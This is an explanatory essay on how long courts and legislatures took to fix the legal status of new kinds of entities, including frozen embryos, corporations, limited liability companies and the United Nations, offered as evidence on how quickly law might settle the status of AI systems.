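# How quickly legal systems have assigned status to new kinds of entities

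## What does it mean to give an entity a legal status, and how is the delay measured?

An entity's legal status is the set of rights, duties and capacities that the law gives it, or gives someone else to hold on its behalf. A new kind of entity has no clear status until somebody decides one, as courts and legislatures have had to do for companies, ships, rivers, trading software and self-driving cars. The time they took varies widely, and it is some of the little evidence available on whether legal institutions could settle the status of advanced AI systems as fast as the technology develops.

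A dispute over two frozen embryos shows what there is to decide. In 1981 Elsa Rios of Los Angeles travelled to a Melbourne hospital for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), then a new procedure, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body. The doctors fertilised three eggs with sperm from an anonymous donor, implanted one and froze the other two. Rios miscarried. In April 1983 she and her husband Mario died in a plane crash in Chile. The embryos, it turned out, might be heirs to a million-dollar fortune, news that stunned hospital officials, according to Time's *Do orphaned embryos have legal rights?*

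The embryos might inherit if they were persons, or form part of the estate if they were property, in which case its executors could dispose of them. A Los Angeles court took neither view in 1985, ruling that the executors had no say over the embryos and that no child born from them would be an heir. The hospital kept both embryos in storage until 1987, when the health minister of the state of Victoria decided to offer them to childless couples, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Legacy of Dead L.A. Couple*.

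### Subjects and objects

The choice between heir and asset follows from a division that most legal systems make between subjects of law, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which hold none. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object causes harm, responsibility normally traces back to a subject, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of a dog. If it can't be traced to a subject, the event counts as an act of God. Attribution means tracing what a thing does to a person who is responsible for it. It lets a legal system deal with many new things without anyone asking what they are, including AI systems, which are objects wherever the law has so far ruled on them.

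A legal person, or subject, is anything that law treats as able to hold its own rights and duties. A natural person is a human being with that status. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that law recognises natural persons simply because they are human, whereas a juridical person, such as a company or a state, is a non-human entity that has been granted its rights and duties. (Other writers prefer "artificial", "juristic" or "fictional" person.) Alexander and colleagues write that law constitutes the juridical person and recognises the natural one. A legislature can dissolve a company, but not a human being.

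Scholars disagree about how old and how strict the division between persons and things is. Alexander and colleagues trace it to ancient Rome. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, thinks this is probably a misreading. The Roman jurist Gaius arranged his textbook under persons, things and actions, but he discussed slaves under both persons and things, so he is unlikely to have meant the two categories to exclude each other. Kurki argues that European scholars developed the strict division from the sixteenth century onwards, and that the legal philosopher John Austin later brought it into English-speaking law. If he is right, a court has more than two options when an entity is hard to classify.

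The Supreme Court of Tennessee took such a third course in *Davis v. Davis* (1992). Mary Sue and Junior Davis had frozen embryos in a Knoxville clinic when he filed for divorce in February 1989. They had signed no agreement about the embryos, Tennessee had no statute on the matter, and no earlier case matched the facts, although some 20,000 frozen embryos were in storage in the United States. The trial judge called the embryos human beings and gave Mary Sue Davis "custody", in the best interest of the "children". The Court of Appeals gave the couple joint control, on reasoning that seemed to treat the embryos as property. The state Supreme Court rejected both views. It placed the embryos in "an interim category that entitles them to special respect" and left decisions about them to the two people who had supplied the egg and sperm.

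A ruling that something is not a person, and that somebody else decides or answers for it, also gives it a legal status. Such a ruling can fix its position as firmly as a grant of personhood would. Chesterman gives the example of contracts concluded by software. Statutes validate these contracts and treat the software's errors as its user's, without making the software a person.

### Personhood as a bundle

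Most jurists have treated personhood as a yes-or-no matter. An entity is a legal person if it holds any right or duty or, on some versions, has the capacity to hold one. Kurki objects that this definition is too broad. Animal welfare laws arguably give animals rights, and slaves in the United States before the Civil War could appeal against criminal convictions, yet lawyers class neither as legal persons. He proposes that personhood is somewhat like ownership, a bundle of separable "incidents", and that a legal person is an entity with a large number of them. He concedes that this blurs the boundary between legal persons and other entities.

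Some of the incidents are passive, meaning that they require no ability to act. An infant has all of these. The law protects its life, liberty and body, and nobody may own it. It can own property and benefit from contracts that others make in its name, and a representative can sue for it. The active incidents are the power to run one's own affairs without a representative and the responsibility for one's crimes and civil wrongs. Adults of sound mind normally have both the passive and the active incidents.

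Some historical combinations were odder. American law treated slaves as nonpersons for most purposes but as persons when a prosecutor wanted to charge them. Under the common-law doctrine of coverture, a married woman's status largely merged into her husband's. A medieval outlaw in England or Sweden lost his rights but did not become a thing, since nobody could legally own him. Constitutional protection is also a separate part of legal status. Companies have some constitutional rights in the United States, but in Europe they typically fall outside fundamental-rights law, according to Kurki, who warns that he is generalising greatly.

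Louisiana gives IVF embryos some of the rights of legal persons by statute, but not all. The Louisiana Legislature's *Capacity* (1986) makes a viable IVF embryo a juridical person until implantation, able to sue and be sued. A companion section, *Destruction* (1986), forbids intentionally destroying it. But under *Inheritance rights* (1986) it generally inherits nothing unless a live birth follows, so the Rios embryos could have been juridical persons in Louisiana without being heirs.

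The question of when an entity became a legal person may therefore have several correct answers, one for owning property, another for suing and another for paying damages. Some labels, though, settle most of these questions together. Kurki points out that once a court knows something is a limited company, it can infer most of its other rights and duties, with some exceptions. So a legislature settles more questions by putting a new entity into an existing category than a court does by granting it one right. The trial judge in the Davis case relied on this kind of inference when he called the embryos children and then applied the test that courts use for children. The Supreme Court of Tennessee thought that treating embryos as persons would doubtless have outlawed IVF programmes in the state.

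### Usefulness and moral worth

Chesterman divides the reasons for granting personhood into instrumental and inherent ones. An instrumental reason is that the grant is useful. Companies are the usual example, since separate personality lets a business continue when its members change.

The United Nations is a less familiar example. In December 1948 the General Assembly asked whether the organisation could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to its agents, a question the UN Charter did not expressly settle. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that subjects of law within one system do not have to be alike in their nature or in the extent of their rights, and that their nature depends on what the community requires. The Court concluded that the UN had international personality because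 it needed that personality to achieve the purposes states had given it, and the argument did not depend on whether the UN deserved it.

Practical considerations can also weigh against granting legal personhood. Chesterman worries that a new legal person may shield others from liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay damages, and the car would probably own nothing.

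An inherent reason for granting a status is that the entity is owed it for its own sake. Chesterman puts the recognition of enslaved people, women and indigenous peoples in this category and describes it as a political achievement won over centuries. More facts may not resolve a dispute of this kind. Kurki observes that two people can agree on all the science about plants and still disagree on whether a plant can hold rights. Even agreement on the moral point may not change the outcome in court, because a moral reason to recognise an entity does not by itself oblige a judge to do so. Some grants also have mixed motives. Making a sacred river a legal person may make it easier to sue over pollution and also express respect for a people's beliefs.

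### Four dates

The delay can be measured between any two of at least four dates in the legal history of a new kind of entity. Arrival is the date an entity of that kind is first in real use. The first ruling is the first statute, court decision or official interpretation that fixes the legal position of such an entity in any jurisdiction. The general rule dates from when a standing rule covers every entity of the kind in a jurisdiction, without case-by-case permission. Settlement comes when most comparable jurisdictions have a rule and the main disputes about it have ended.

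Suppose engineers moor the first inhabited floating town off a coast in 1950. In 1953 it breaks loose and damages a pier, and a court holds that the town is a vessel, so its owner must pay. For the next 25 years, each new town needs its own government permit. In 1978 a statute replaces the permits with one rule for all floating towns in the country. Other coastal states then copy the statute or write their own. Disputes over taxes and wrecks continue, but by 2005 most coastal states have a rule and the disputes are over.

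| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival (1950) | First ruling (1953) | 3 years |
| Arrival (1950) | General rule (1978) | 28 years |
| Arrival (1950) | Settlement (2005) | 55 years |
| First ruling (1953) | General rule (1978) | 25 years |
| General rule (1978) | Settlement (2005) | 27 years |

Someone could accurately cite the three years to argue that law keeps up with technology, or the 55 to argue that it does not. Which delay matters depends on who is asking. The owner of the pier needed only the first ruling. A bank deciding whether to lend to builders of floating towns would want the general rule, and a company operating in a dozen countries would want settlement.

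### How the measurement goes wrong

The start date is the easiest part to get wrong, often because sources record disputes better than inventions. States adopted the UN Charter in June 1945, and the International Court of Justice gave its opinion in April 1949, nearly four years later. The delay is only a little over four months if it is counted from the General Assembly's question. This shorter figure measures how fast a court answers once somebody asks, and leaves out the time before anyone had a reason to ask, which for some entities is most of the history. Counting prototypes can make the delay look too long. If an empty test platform from 1938 counts as the first floating town, every delay measured from arrival grows by 12 years, although nobody was aboard and there was little for a court to decide.

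Selection bias is harder to correct. Histories of legal personhood tend to follow the entities that obtained it rather than those that were refused. If three kinds of entity became legal persons after 10, 20 and 30 years, and courts refused two others after two and three years and held their owners responsible, the average delay would be 20 years for the recognised entities and 13 years for all five. If the refusals were slow instead, leaving them out would make the delay look too short. Histories also rarely mention new things that fitted an existing category from the start, because they produced no landmark case, and a sample without them makes law look slower than it is.

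Cases that are still unresolved make the average delay harder to measure. Suppose three entities reached settlement after 10, 20 and 30 years, and a fourth arrived 15 years ago and is still in dispute. Leaving out the fourth gives an average of 20 years. Entering it as 15 lowers the average to just under 19, so an unresolved dispute makes the law look faster, even though the fourth delay will exceed 15 years by an unknown amount. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they count each case only for as long as it has been observed. At year 10, one of the four cases closes, leaving 75 per cent open. At year 15, the unfinished case drops out of the count, leaving two. One of those closes at year 20, which halves the open share to 37.5 per cent, and the last closes at year 30. This method gives an average delay of a little over 21 years.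 It assumes that the unfinished case will turn out like the finished cases that lasted at least as long, which is doubtful if the hard cases are the ones that stay open. With so few cases, no average is very reliable.

The legal status of frozen embryos is still changing. The first ruling came at most four years after the Melbourne freezing of 1981, and Louisiana had a general rule after five. Louisiana was still rewriting its rules 39 years later, though a study that ended in 1986 might have counted the case as settled quickly. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 116 (SB 156)* (2025) describes new definitions of a viable embryo and a new requirement that parties to a dispute follow their IVF agreement before they turn to the courts.

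Other states have not converged on Louisiana's answer or on Tennessee's. In December 2020 a patient wandered into the storage room of a fertility clinic in Mobile, Alabama, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. The parents sued under an 1872 statute on the wrongful death of a minor child. The trial court dismissed those claims, ruling that an embryo in storage was neither a "person" nor a "child". The Supreme Court of Alabama disagreed in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024) and held that the statute covers unborn children both inside and outside a womb. The parents had also pleaded negligence in case the courts decided that the embryos were property.

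## How long did it take to settle the legal position of corporations?

Courts and legislatures took more than three centuries to establish the present legal status of business corporations, compared with the about 45 years they have so far spent arguing over frozen embryos. A modern company is a legal person separate from its shareholders. Its capital stays in the business when a shareholder leaves, its shareholders do not owe its debts, and almost anyone can form one by filing some papers. It can also commit crimes and, in the United States, claim constitutional rights. Corporations gained these features one at a time, some of them generations apart.

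### Towns, colleges and a hospital

Lawyers treated groups as single holders of rights long before businesses made much use of the idea. The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that a debt owed to a corporate body is not owed to its members, and that the members are not liable for its debts. Medieval boroughs, monasteries, guilds and universities held land and went to court in their own names, and they continued to exist after their members died.

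By 1612 English judges could describe a corporation with some confidence. Thomas Sutton had left much of his fortune to a hospital and school he founded in London. His heirs argued that the charity had not been properly set up, so no legal person existed to receive the gift. The judges upheld the charity in the Case of Sutton's Hospital. Sir Edward Coke wrote in his report of the case that a corporation of many people is "invisible, immortal" and exists only in the eyes of the law. He also wrote that it could not commit treason or be excommunicated, because it had no soul.

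This established that a corporation could own property. A hospital has no investors, so nobody needed to ask whether investors could take their money back or who would pay if the corporation went bankrupt. Those questions came up in the Asian trade, and the Dutch government had to answer one of them that same year.

### The Dutch company

Merchants in the Dutch Republic started sending ships to Asia in 1595 and sent 80 in seven years. Each expedition had its own investors, much as merchants had long shared the cost of a single ship. Rivalry between the ports weakened the Dutch against Spain and Portugal, so in March 1602 the States General, the assembly that governed the Republic, merged the competing ventures into the Dutch East India Company. Its charter, translated in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009), gave it a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade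 east of the Cape of Good Hope and allowed it to build forts, keep soldiers and make contracts with foreign princes. Any resident of the Republic could invest any amount.

The Dutch East India Company's 1602 charter did not give it permanent capital, since any investor could withdraw his money after ten years. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) shows that the founders thought of the 6.4 million guilders they raised as a revolving fund, in which sales of one fleet's spices would pay for the next fleet. The directors were to wind up the company in 1612, and investors could then decide whether to join a successor.

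According to Gelderblom and colleagues, the company had two modern features from the start: investors could sell their shares, and they were not liable for the company's debts. The directors, however, were liable. Each of the company's six local branches, called chambers, equipped its own ships and raised its own loans, for which its directors pledged their persons and goods. When the Middelburg chamber fell badly behind on its import duties in 1611, the province of Zeeland threatened to imprison the directors for debt instead of seizing the chamber's property.

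War disrupted the plan for a revolving fund. Admiral Cornelis Matelieff came home in 1608 and urged the company to set up a permanent base in Asia under a governor-general. The company was already spending more than 400,000 guilders a year on fighting, and its sales barely covered that. The coming liquidation made long-term spending hard to justify. Current investors had no reason to pay for forts that would benefit later investors, and new investors would not invest in the successor to a company that had achieved little. Matelieff proposed that the company ignore the liquidation.

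Isaac Lemaire, a former director, protested to the Republic's leading statesman that skipping the liquidation would be illegal and unfair to shareholders. The charter supported him. The directors tried to appease the shareholders with dividends totalling 162.5 per cent of their investment, but the company lacked the cash to pay them and offered most of the amount in spices, which few shareholders wanted. In July 1612 the States General nonetheless allowed the company to skip the liquidation, and the directors spread the unpaid dividends over the next four years. The government thus created the first permanent capital in a business corporation by overriding a right it had written into the charter ten years earlier.

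Investors who had just lost that right were unlikely to buy more shares, so the company had to borrow, which made the directors' personal liability a bigger problem. In 1613 the directors tried to get around it by taking out an insurance policy guaranteeing that one fleet would bring in at least 3.2 million guilders. Nearly all the insurers were shareholders to whom the company still owed dividends, and the company never made a claim, although the conditions for one were probably met. In 1617 all the directors signed a contract to share liability for future loans, and their successors had to sign it too. Gelderblom and colleagues infer that the directors did not yet think a chamber could owe money in its own name, because if it could, their successors would not have needed to sign.

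By March 1623 the debts exceeded 8 million guilders, enough to ruin every director. But in December 1621 the Supreme Court of Holland and Zeeland had ruled that the company, and not its directors, was liable to investors cheated in a fraud dating back to 1608. Clerks had entered fictitious share transfers in the Amsterdam books. By July 1622 the Middelburg chamber had also begun to issue bonds signed by bookkeepers instead of directors, without the usual pledge of person and goods. Lenders in Amsterdam wanted to know who now owed them the money. In October 1623 the Amsterdam directors resolved that nobody who signed a bond was personally liable for it, and that future bonds would say so.

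The renewed charter, which took effect in January 1623, left the clause on directors' liability unchanged, so this last feature began as a resolution by debtors about their own debts. Gelderblom and colleagues do not know what made the directors so bold, but they suspect it was the judgment of 1621. They conclude that "legal form followed economic function". The order of events supports this conclusion, because each new feature dealt with a shortage of money that the previous one had left or made worse. The process took 21 years and settled the position of only one company. Any other Dutch business needed its own charter to claim the same position.

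### The English company

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company at the end of 1600, before the Dutch company existed. For more than half a century it raised money through terminable stocks. Investors subscribed for a voyage or a number of years, after which the company paid everything back and raised new money. Jennings (2024), in *The English East India Company's Transition to a Permanent Capital, 1600-1685*, explains that this protected investors against bad directors, because directors regularly had to persuade investors to trust them with more money. It also made forts and other long-lived assets hard to pay for. Even so, Gelderblom and colleagues report that the seven voyages of 1609 to 1612 paid average dividends of 174 per cent.

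The usual account is that the English East India Company acquired permanent capital in 1657, when Oliver Cromwell granted it a new charter. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom and colleagues, 2017) accepts that date and offers a political reason for the delay. It argues that investors who lock up their money lose control of it, so they will do so only where the government is unlikely to seize it. The Dutch Republic had a weak executive from the start, while the English had to wait until the Civil War put the crown under parliamentary control. The Dutch half of this argument is a little hard to reconcile with the events of 1612, when the States General took away investors' right to withdraw their money. But this was not confiscation, and the Dutch shareholders could still sell their shares.

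Jennings (2025), in *Transition to a permanent capital*, doubts the date. No copy of Cromwell's charter survives, and Charles II's charter of 1661, supposedly a close copy, does not mention locking in capital. The company's contract with the investors of 1657 allowed them to withdraw in 1664, and as that date approached the directors discussed what to do if many did. Jennings thinks the right to withdraw probably ended with a new contract in March 1665. The evidence for this is also thin, since the contract survives only as a summary in an editor's footnote. But the company's minutes never again record the directors discussing withdrawals, and from 1668 anyone who bought shares had to swear to abide by the 1665 contract.

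Even then, the shareholders could have voted to allow withdrawals again or to liquidate the company. That became less likely as large investors accumulated votes, and by 1671 about 38 people held some 40 per cent of them. A conference paper, *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital*, dates the end of the process to 1698, when the company lent its entire share capital to the Crown on terms that made repayment possible only in theory.

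The English delay was therefore 57, 65 or 98 years, depending on whether one counts to the charter, the contract or the loan. A historian quoted by Jennings wrote that the company passed to its modern basis "with little recognition of the change at the time", which may help explain why scholars disagree about the year.

### From special charters to general laws

Both companies were created by special charter, a grant to one named body. In the early United States, founders petitioned the state legislature for a charter, and the legislature voted on it as a private bill. The resulting statute set how much capital the corporation could raise and what it could do. Some charters also included a monopoly. *From Special Privilege to General Utility* (Hamill, 1999) recounts that few businesses wanted a charter at first. Most Americans farmed, and merchants worked in partnerships. The early charters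 went mainly to towns, churches, schools and charities, and later to banks, canals and turnpikes.

As demand for incorporation grew, the system worked badly. Hilt (2017) explains in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* that petitioning could be slow and expensive, and that the legislature's power to choose who could incorporate gave applicants a reason to bribe legislators. General incorporation laws instead let founders form a corporation by filing a certificate at a government office. New York passed the first such law for manufacturers in 1811. It covered only listed industries and limited each company to $100,000 of capital, nine directors and 20 years of life. It also limited shareholders' liability to the extent of their shares, which the courts took to mean that a shareholder could lose his investment plus an equal amount.

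New York had already let religious congregations incorporate under a general law in 1784, 27 years before it passed one for manufacturers. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law*, Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, sees the early general laws as a kind of subsidy for favoured industries. He points out that the 1811 law covered textiles, glass, metal and paint, which Americans had mostly imported from England until trade disputes interrupted the supply. In 1814, during the war with Britain, New York passed a similar law for owners of privateers, private warships licensed by a government to seize enemy vessels, though Bainbridge found no sign that anyone ever formed a corporation under it. If he is right about the subsidies, that would help to explain why general laws took so long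 to spread to other businesses.

Hamill dated the first general incorporation law in every state. By her count, one of the 22 states and territories had such a law in 1811, 19 of 35 (54 per cent) in 1852, 43 of 47 (91 per cent) in 1875, and all 50 by 1903. Special charters mostly remained available alongside incorporation under the general laws. Iowa banned special charters in 1846, but it took until 1889 for half the states and territories to do so, and seven north-eastern states, including New York, never wrote a ban into their constitutions. South Carolina allowed both methods for 101 years. Hamill's researchers found almost 20,000 special charters issued after 1875, and she dates the start of their real decline to about 1904.

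Hilt went back through the states' laws up to 1860 and found eight general laws for manufacturers that Hamill had missed. These additions change the date of the first such law in seven states.

| State | First general law, Hamill | First general law, Hilt | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 1846 | 1812 | 34 |
| New Jersey | 1846 | 1816 | 30 |
| Georgia | 1876 | 1847 | 29 |
| Illinois | 1852 | 1824 | 28 |
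| Arkansas | 1869 | 1851 | 18 |
| Missouri | 1864 | 1849 | 15 |
| Michigan | 1846 | 1837 | 9 |

For these states, the new dates shorten the delay by 23 years on average. However, the three oldest laws on the list were repealed, New Jersey's after three years, Ohio's after 12 and Illinois's after nine. From 1833, New York was again the only state with a general law for manufacturers. Ohio and New Jersey did not pass another such law until 1846, the date Hamill gives. If only laws that stayed in force count, Hilt's correction does not change the dates for those two states and moves Illinois's by only three years, to 1849.

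The correction matters even less for the country as a whole, because the halfway point falls in 1852 on either list. Adding Hilt's laws to Hamill's totals gives 17 of 35 states and territories with a general law at the end of 1851 and 22 at the end of 1852. Hilt also finds that the share of Americans living in a state or territory with a general law rose from about 30 per cent in the mid-1840s to more than 90 per cent in 1860, so most of the change took place in about 15 years.

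Some of these laws were general only in name. Georgia's applied to "free white citizens", and Maryland's barred free Black people from forming corporations. In Mississippi the governor could refuse any application he thought inexpedient, so founders still needed permission case by case. Conversely, by 1840 the five eastern states that had no general law in 1860 had granted more than twice as many special charters per head as the states that did adopt general laws, so founders there may not have much missed having one.

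The states also disagreed about what a corporation was. Iowa's law of 1847 let even a single person incorporate and exempt his private property from the corporation's debts. Two years later, neighbouring Wisconsin made shareholders liable for all the corporation's debts and gave each of them one vote, however many shares they held. Democrats suspicious of corporate privilege controlled both legislatures. Hilt thinks the Iowans wanted to destroy the privilege by giving it to everyone, while the Wisconsin legislators wanted to restrain the people who had it. Wisconsin dropped both rules in 1858.

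### Registration and limited liability in Britain

In Britain, the Bubble Act of 1720 prohibited people from acting as a corporation without a charter. According to the Insolvency Service's *History of Companies in the British isles*, the Act held back English trade and industry. It had little effect in Scotland, where the common law already allowed companies with transferable shares and a personality separate from their members. Parliament repealed the prohibition in July 1825 with *6 George 4 c.91*. In 1837 it gave the Crown wider powers to grant corporate privileges by letter, but each business still had to apply individually.

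The *Joint Stock Companies Act* of 1844 introduced incorporation by registration. It gave registered companies "the Qualities and Incidents of Corporations, with some Modifications", including that shareholders remained liable for the company's debts. Parliament offered limited liability in a separate act in 1855, 11 years after British companies could first obtain separate personality by registration. *The Joint Stock Companies Act, 1856* then let any seven people with a lawful purpose form a company, with or without limited liability, though not for banking or insurance. The Australian judge Ashley Black gives particular attention to separate personality and limited liability in a lecture on the company's history, Black (2016), *Development of Corporations law*.

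The law was still unclear on how separate a company was from someone who owned nearly all of it. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, turned his business into a company in 1892. He took 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five children held one each, giving the company the seven members the law required. The company failed, and its liquidator argued that Salomon should pay its debts. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal agreed. The appeal judges thought the six relatives were a pretence and that Parliament had never meant to give limited liability to one man trading alone.

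The House of Lords reversed them in November 1896, in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*. Lord Halsbury thought the main, and perhaps only, question was "whether the respondent company was a company at all". The statute required seven members but set no minimum number of shares for each, so it was a company, and its debts were not Salomon's. The decision came 52 years after England's first registration act. Iowa's legislature had written the same result into its statute in 1847.

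### Constitutional rights and crimes

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868, forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the railroad complained of unequal treatment because California taxed railroads on the full value of their property, while other owners could deduct their mortgages. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told them that the Supreme Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the clause covered corporations, because all the justices thought it did. The court reporter printed the remark at the head of the published case. Lawyers often cite the case as deciding that a corporation is a person under the clause, although the Court did not quite do that.

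The opinion that followed decided the tax dispute on a different ground, that state officials had wrongly included the railroad's fences in their valuation. The most famous statement of corporate constitutional personhood was therefore made without reasoning and is not part of the decision. The Court put the rule into an opinion two years later, in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888), saying briefly that corporations are associations of individuals. The rule therefore took 20 years to establish after the Fourteenth Amendment, or 18 if Waite's remark counts as a ruling. The Court has since decided one at a time whether other constitutional rights apply to corporations, and was still doing so in 2010, when it struck down limits on corporate political spending in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*.

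Criminal liability took longer, partly because most serious crimes require a guilty mind, a difficulty that Coke had put in terms of souls. In 1842 English judges allowed a railway company to be prosecuted, but only for failing to carry out works that a statute required, which involves no intention. The US Supreme Court went further in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). A manager at the railroad had secretly refunded part of the published freight rate to sugar shippers. A federal statute of 1903 made this a crime and treated employees' acts as the company's own. The railroad objected that a fine would punish innocent shareholders.

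The Court upheld the conviction by attributing the employee's acts and intention to the company. Civil courts already made companies pay for wrongs that employees committed in the course of their work, and the justices saw no reason why Congress could not extend this method to crimes. They also reasoned that corporations by then carried on most of the country's business, and that immunity would have left the government with little means of controlling it. English courts did not accept that a company could have a criminal intention until 1944, and France introduced general criminal liability for companies in 1994.

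### The delays

A corporation cannot exist until some authority creates it, so its arrival and the first ruling on its separate personality fall on the same day. The first rulings on its other features came later. The table counts arrival from the English charter of 1600. It uses the British acts of 1844 and 1855 as the general rules on personality and limited liability, and the American decision of 1909 as the general rule on criminal liability. It treats personality as settled by *Salomon*, and limited liability as settled in 1931, when California, a late exception, stopped making shareholders pay a proportion of their company's debts.

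| From | To | Separate personality | Shareholders' limited liability | Liability for crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | First ruling | 0 years (1600) | 2 years (1602) | 242 years (1842) |
| Arrival | General rule | 244 years (1844) | 255 years (1855) | 309 years (1909) |
| Arrival | Settlement | 296 years (1896) | 331 years (1931) | at least 394 years (1994) |
| First ruling | General rule | 244 years | 253 years | 67 years |
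| General rule | Settlement | 52 years | 76 years | at least 85 years |

Several of these dates are debatable. If the main question was whether businesses could incorporate without special permission, it was arguably settled in about 1875, when nine in ten American states and territories had a general incorporation law, as did Britain, France and Germany. That date would shorten the figure for separate personality by 21 years, leaving it above 270.

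The start date matters more, because a count from 1600 includes two centuries in which few businesses wanted to be corporations. New York chartered only three manufacturing companies before 1809, then 25 in 1809 and 1810. It passed its general incorporation law in 1811, within about two years of the rise in demand. It is harder to adjust for low demand in England, because the Bubble Act was in force for 105 years and nobody can say how many companies people would have formed without it.

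## How fast were newer kinds of organisation accepted?

It took 92 years, from 1811 to 1903, for every American state to pass a general incorporation law. All 50 states accepted the limited liability company (LLC), a newer business form, within 19 years, and 48 of them passed their laws between April 1990 and June 1996. In *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company*, Hamill (1998) reconstructed the LLC's history from the unpublished letters and memoranda of the people who invented the form and lobbied for it. She saw part of that history herself as a lawyer at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, from 1990 to 1994.

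### An oil company's bill

Before 1977, the owners of an American business generally had to form a corporation if they all wanted limited liability. The corporation paid tax on its profits, and the shareholders paid tax again on what they received. A partnership's profits were taxed only once, and partners could deduct its losses from their other income, but general partners were personally liable for its debts. Hamilton Brothers Oil Company of Denver wanted both limited liability and partnership taxation, because oil exploration is risky and its investors valued being able to deduct losses.

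Since the late 1960s the company had got both by using a Panamanian form, the limitada. But a limitada could not raise more than $500,000 or have companies as members, and nobody knew whether American courts would respect its limited liability. Frank Burke, who advised the company, drafted a bill for an American equivalent. Hamill's *The Story of LLCs* points out that Burke could have recommended a limited partnership with a corporation as its general partner, which would have achieved much the same result.

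Alaska's legislature considered the bill in April 1975 and again in 1976. The second time, it passed the state Senate by 14 votes to 4 but failed in a House committee, apparently for unrelated political reasons. The company's advisers took an identical bill to Wyoming, which enacted it without difficulty on 4 March 1977. Hamill attributes the bill's success there to the advisers' persistence, the lack of organised opposition and lobbyists' easy access to the legislatures of small states.

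### Eleven years at the tax authority

Wyoming could give the LLC limited liability, but only the IRS could decide whether to tax it as a partnership. The IRS looked for four features typical of a corporation: limited liability, centralised management, freely transferable interests and continued existence after a member left. An unincorporated business that lacked any two of them counted as a partnership.

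Burke's bill removed the last two. A member could transfer a complete interest only if all the other members consented. The company dissolved when a member died, retired or went bankrupt, unless all the others agreed to continue. The Wyoming LLC therefore formally passed the test, even with limited liability.

Hamilton Brothers asked the IRS to confirm this in May 1977. The IRS agreed in November 1980, in a private letter to the company. At about the same time it proposed regulations that would have taxed all limited liability companies (LLCs) as corporations. It received 60 or more objections, mostly from bar associations and from law firms acting for equipment-leasing trusts and Americans with foreign businesses, whose own tax treatment was at risk. The IRS withdrew the proposal in early 1983 and began a study that lasted more than five years. By then only Florida had followed Wyoming,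 in April 1982, and fewer than 100 businesses had become LLCs.

On 2 September 1988 the IRS published Revenue Ruling 88-76, which classed Wyoming LLCs as partnerships. The ruling gave the four features equal weight, so limited liability alone did not make a business a corporation. Before the ruling, businesses that used a state's LLC law risked a second layer of tax. Any taxpayer could rely on a public ruling, and federal income tax applies in every state, so another legislature could now copy Wyoming's provisions and expect the same treatment.

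| Years | States passing their first LLC law | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | 2 | 2 |
| 1983–1989 | 0 | 2 |
| 1990–1991 | 6 | 8 |
| 1992 | 10 | 18 |
| 1993 | 18 | 36 |
| 1994 | 11 | 47 |
| 1995–1996 | 3 | 50 |

One other state passed an LLC law in the eleven and a half years between Wyoming's law and the ruling. The remaining 48 states passed theirs over the next seven years and nine months, about six a year, ending with Hawaii in June 1996. Alaska passed its law in June 1994, 19 years after its legislators first saw the idea.

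The ruling was probably one of several causes. No state acted for more than 19 months afterwards, partly because lawyers had little experience of LLCs and did not know whether one state's courts would respect limited liability granted by another. The Wyoming rules on transfer and dissolution also suited only small firms and joint ventures. From 1990, committees of the American Bar Association pressed the IRS to relax its requirements, and ten volunteers met by conference call every Saturday for two years to draft a model act. IRS lawyers informally advised state drafting committees.

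Demand for LLCs had changed too. Before 1986, profitable businesses mostly paid less tax as corporations than as partnerships, so they had little reason to want LLCs. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 reversed this. It also stopped most investors from using a partnership's losses. The LLC had been invented for that purpose, but Burke's group, which invented it, never got to use it. If the IRS had agreed in 1977, the LLC might still have remained a niche form for oil ventures until 1986. The IRS may therefore have caused about two years of the delay for most businesses.

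The IRS abandoned the four-part test in December 1996 and taxed LLCs as partnerships unless they chose otherwise. By Hamill's figures, 809,000 businesses filed tax returns as LLCs for 2001.

### The United Nations

The United Nations obtained its legal status from a court less than four years after states adopted its Charter. Its status became an urgent question because people were killing its agents, including Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, whom gunmen assassinated in Jerusalem in September 1948. By custom a state claims compensation for harm to its own nationals, but the UN is not a state and has no nationals. Israel did not join the UN until May 1949, so a right to claim only against members might not have been enough.

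Besides the UN's need for legal personality, the International Court of Justice relied on duties that states had already accepted. Members had to assist the UN and carry out the decisions of its Security Council. A 1946 convention gave the UN and the states that signed it rights and duties towards each other, and the judges found it hard to see how that could work unless the UN was an international person. The extent of the UN's rights depended on its purposes and functions, and being an international person did not make it a state or give it the same rights as one.

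The UN's functions included sending people into dangerous places. The International Court of Justice reasoned that the UN could not work effectively if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on every claim. All 15 judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself, and 11 of them held that it could also claim for the harm to the victim. The majority thought that an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might lose his independence, and that a stateless agent would have no government to protect him. The Charter did not mention such a power, but they held that the UN had whatever powers were essential to its duties. The Court's predecessor had applied the same principle to the International Labour Organization in 1926.

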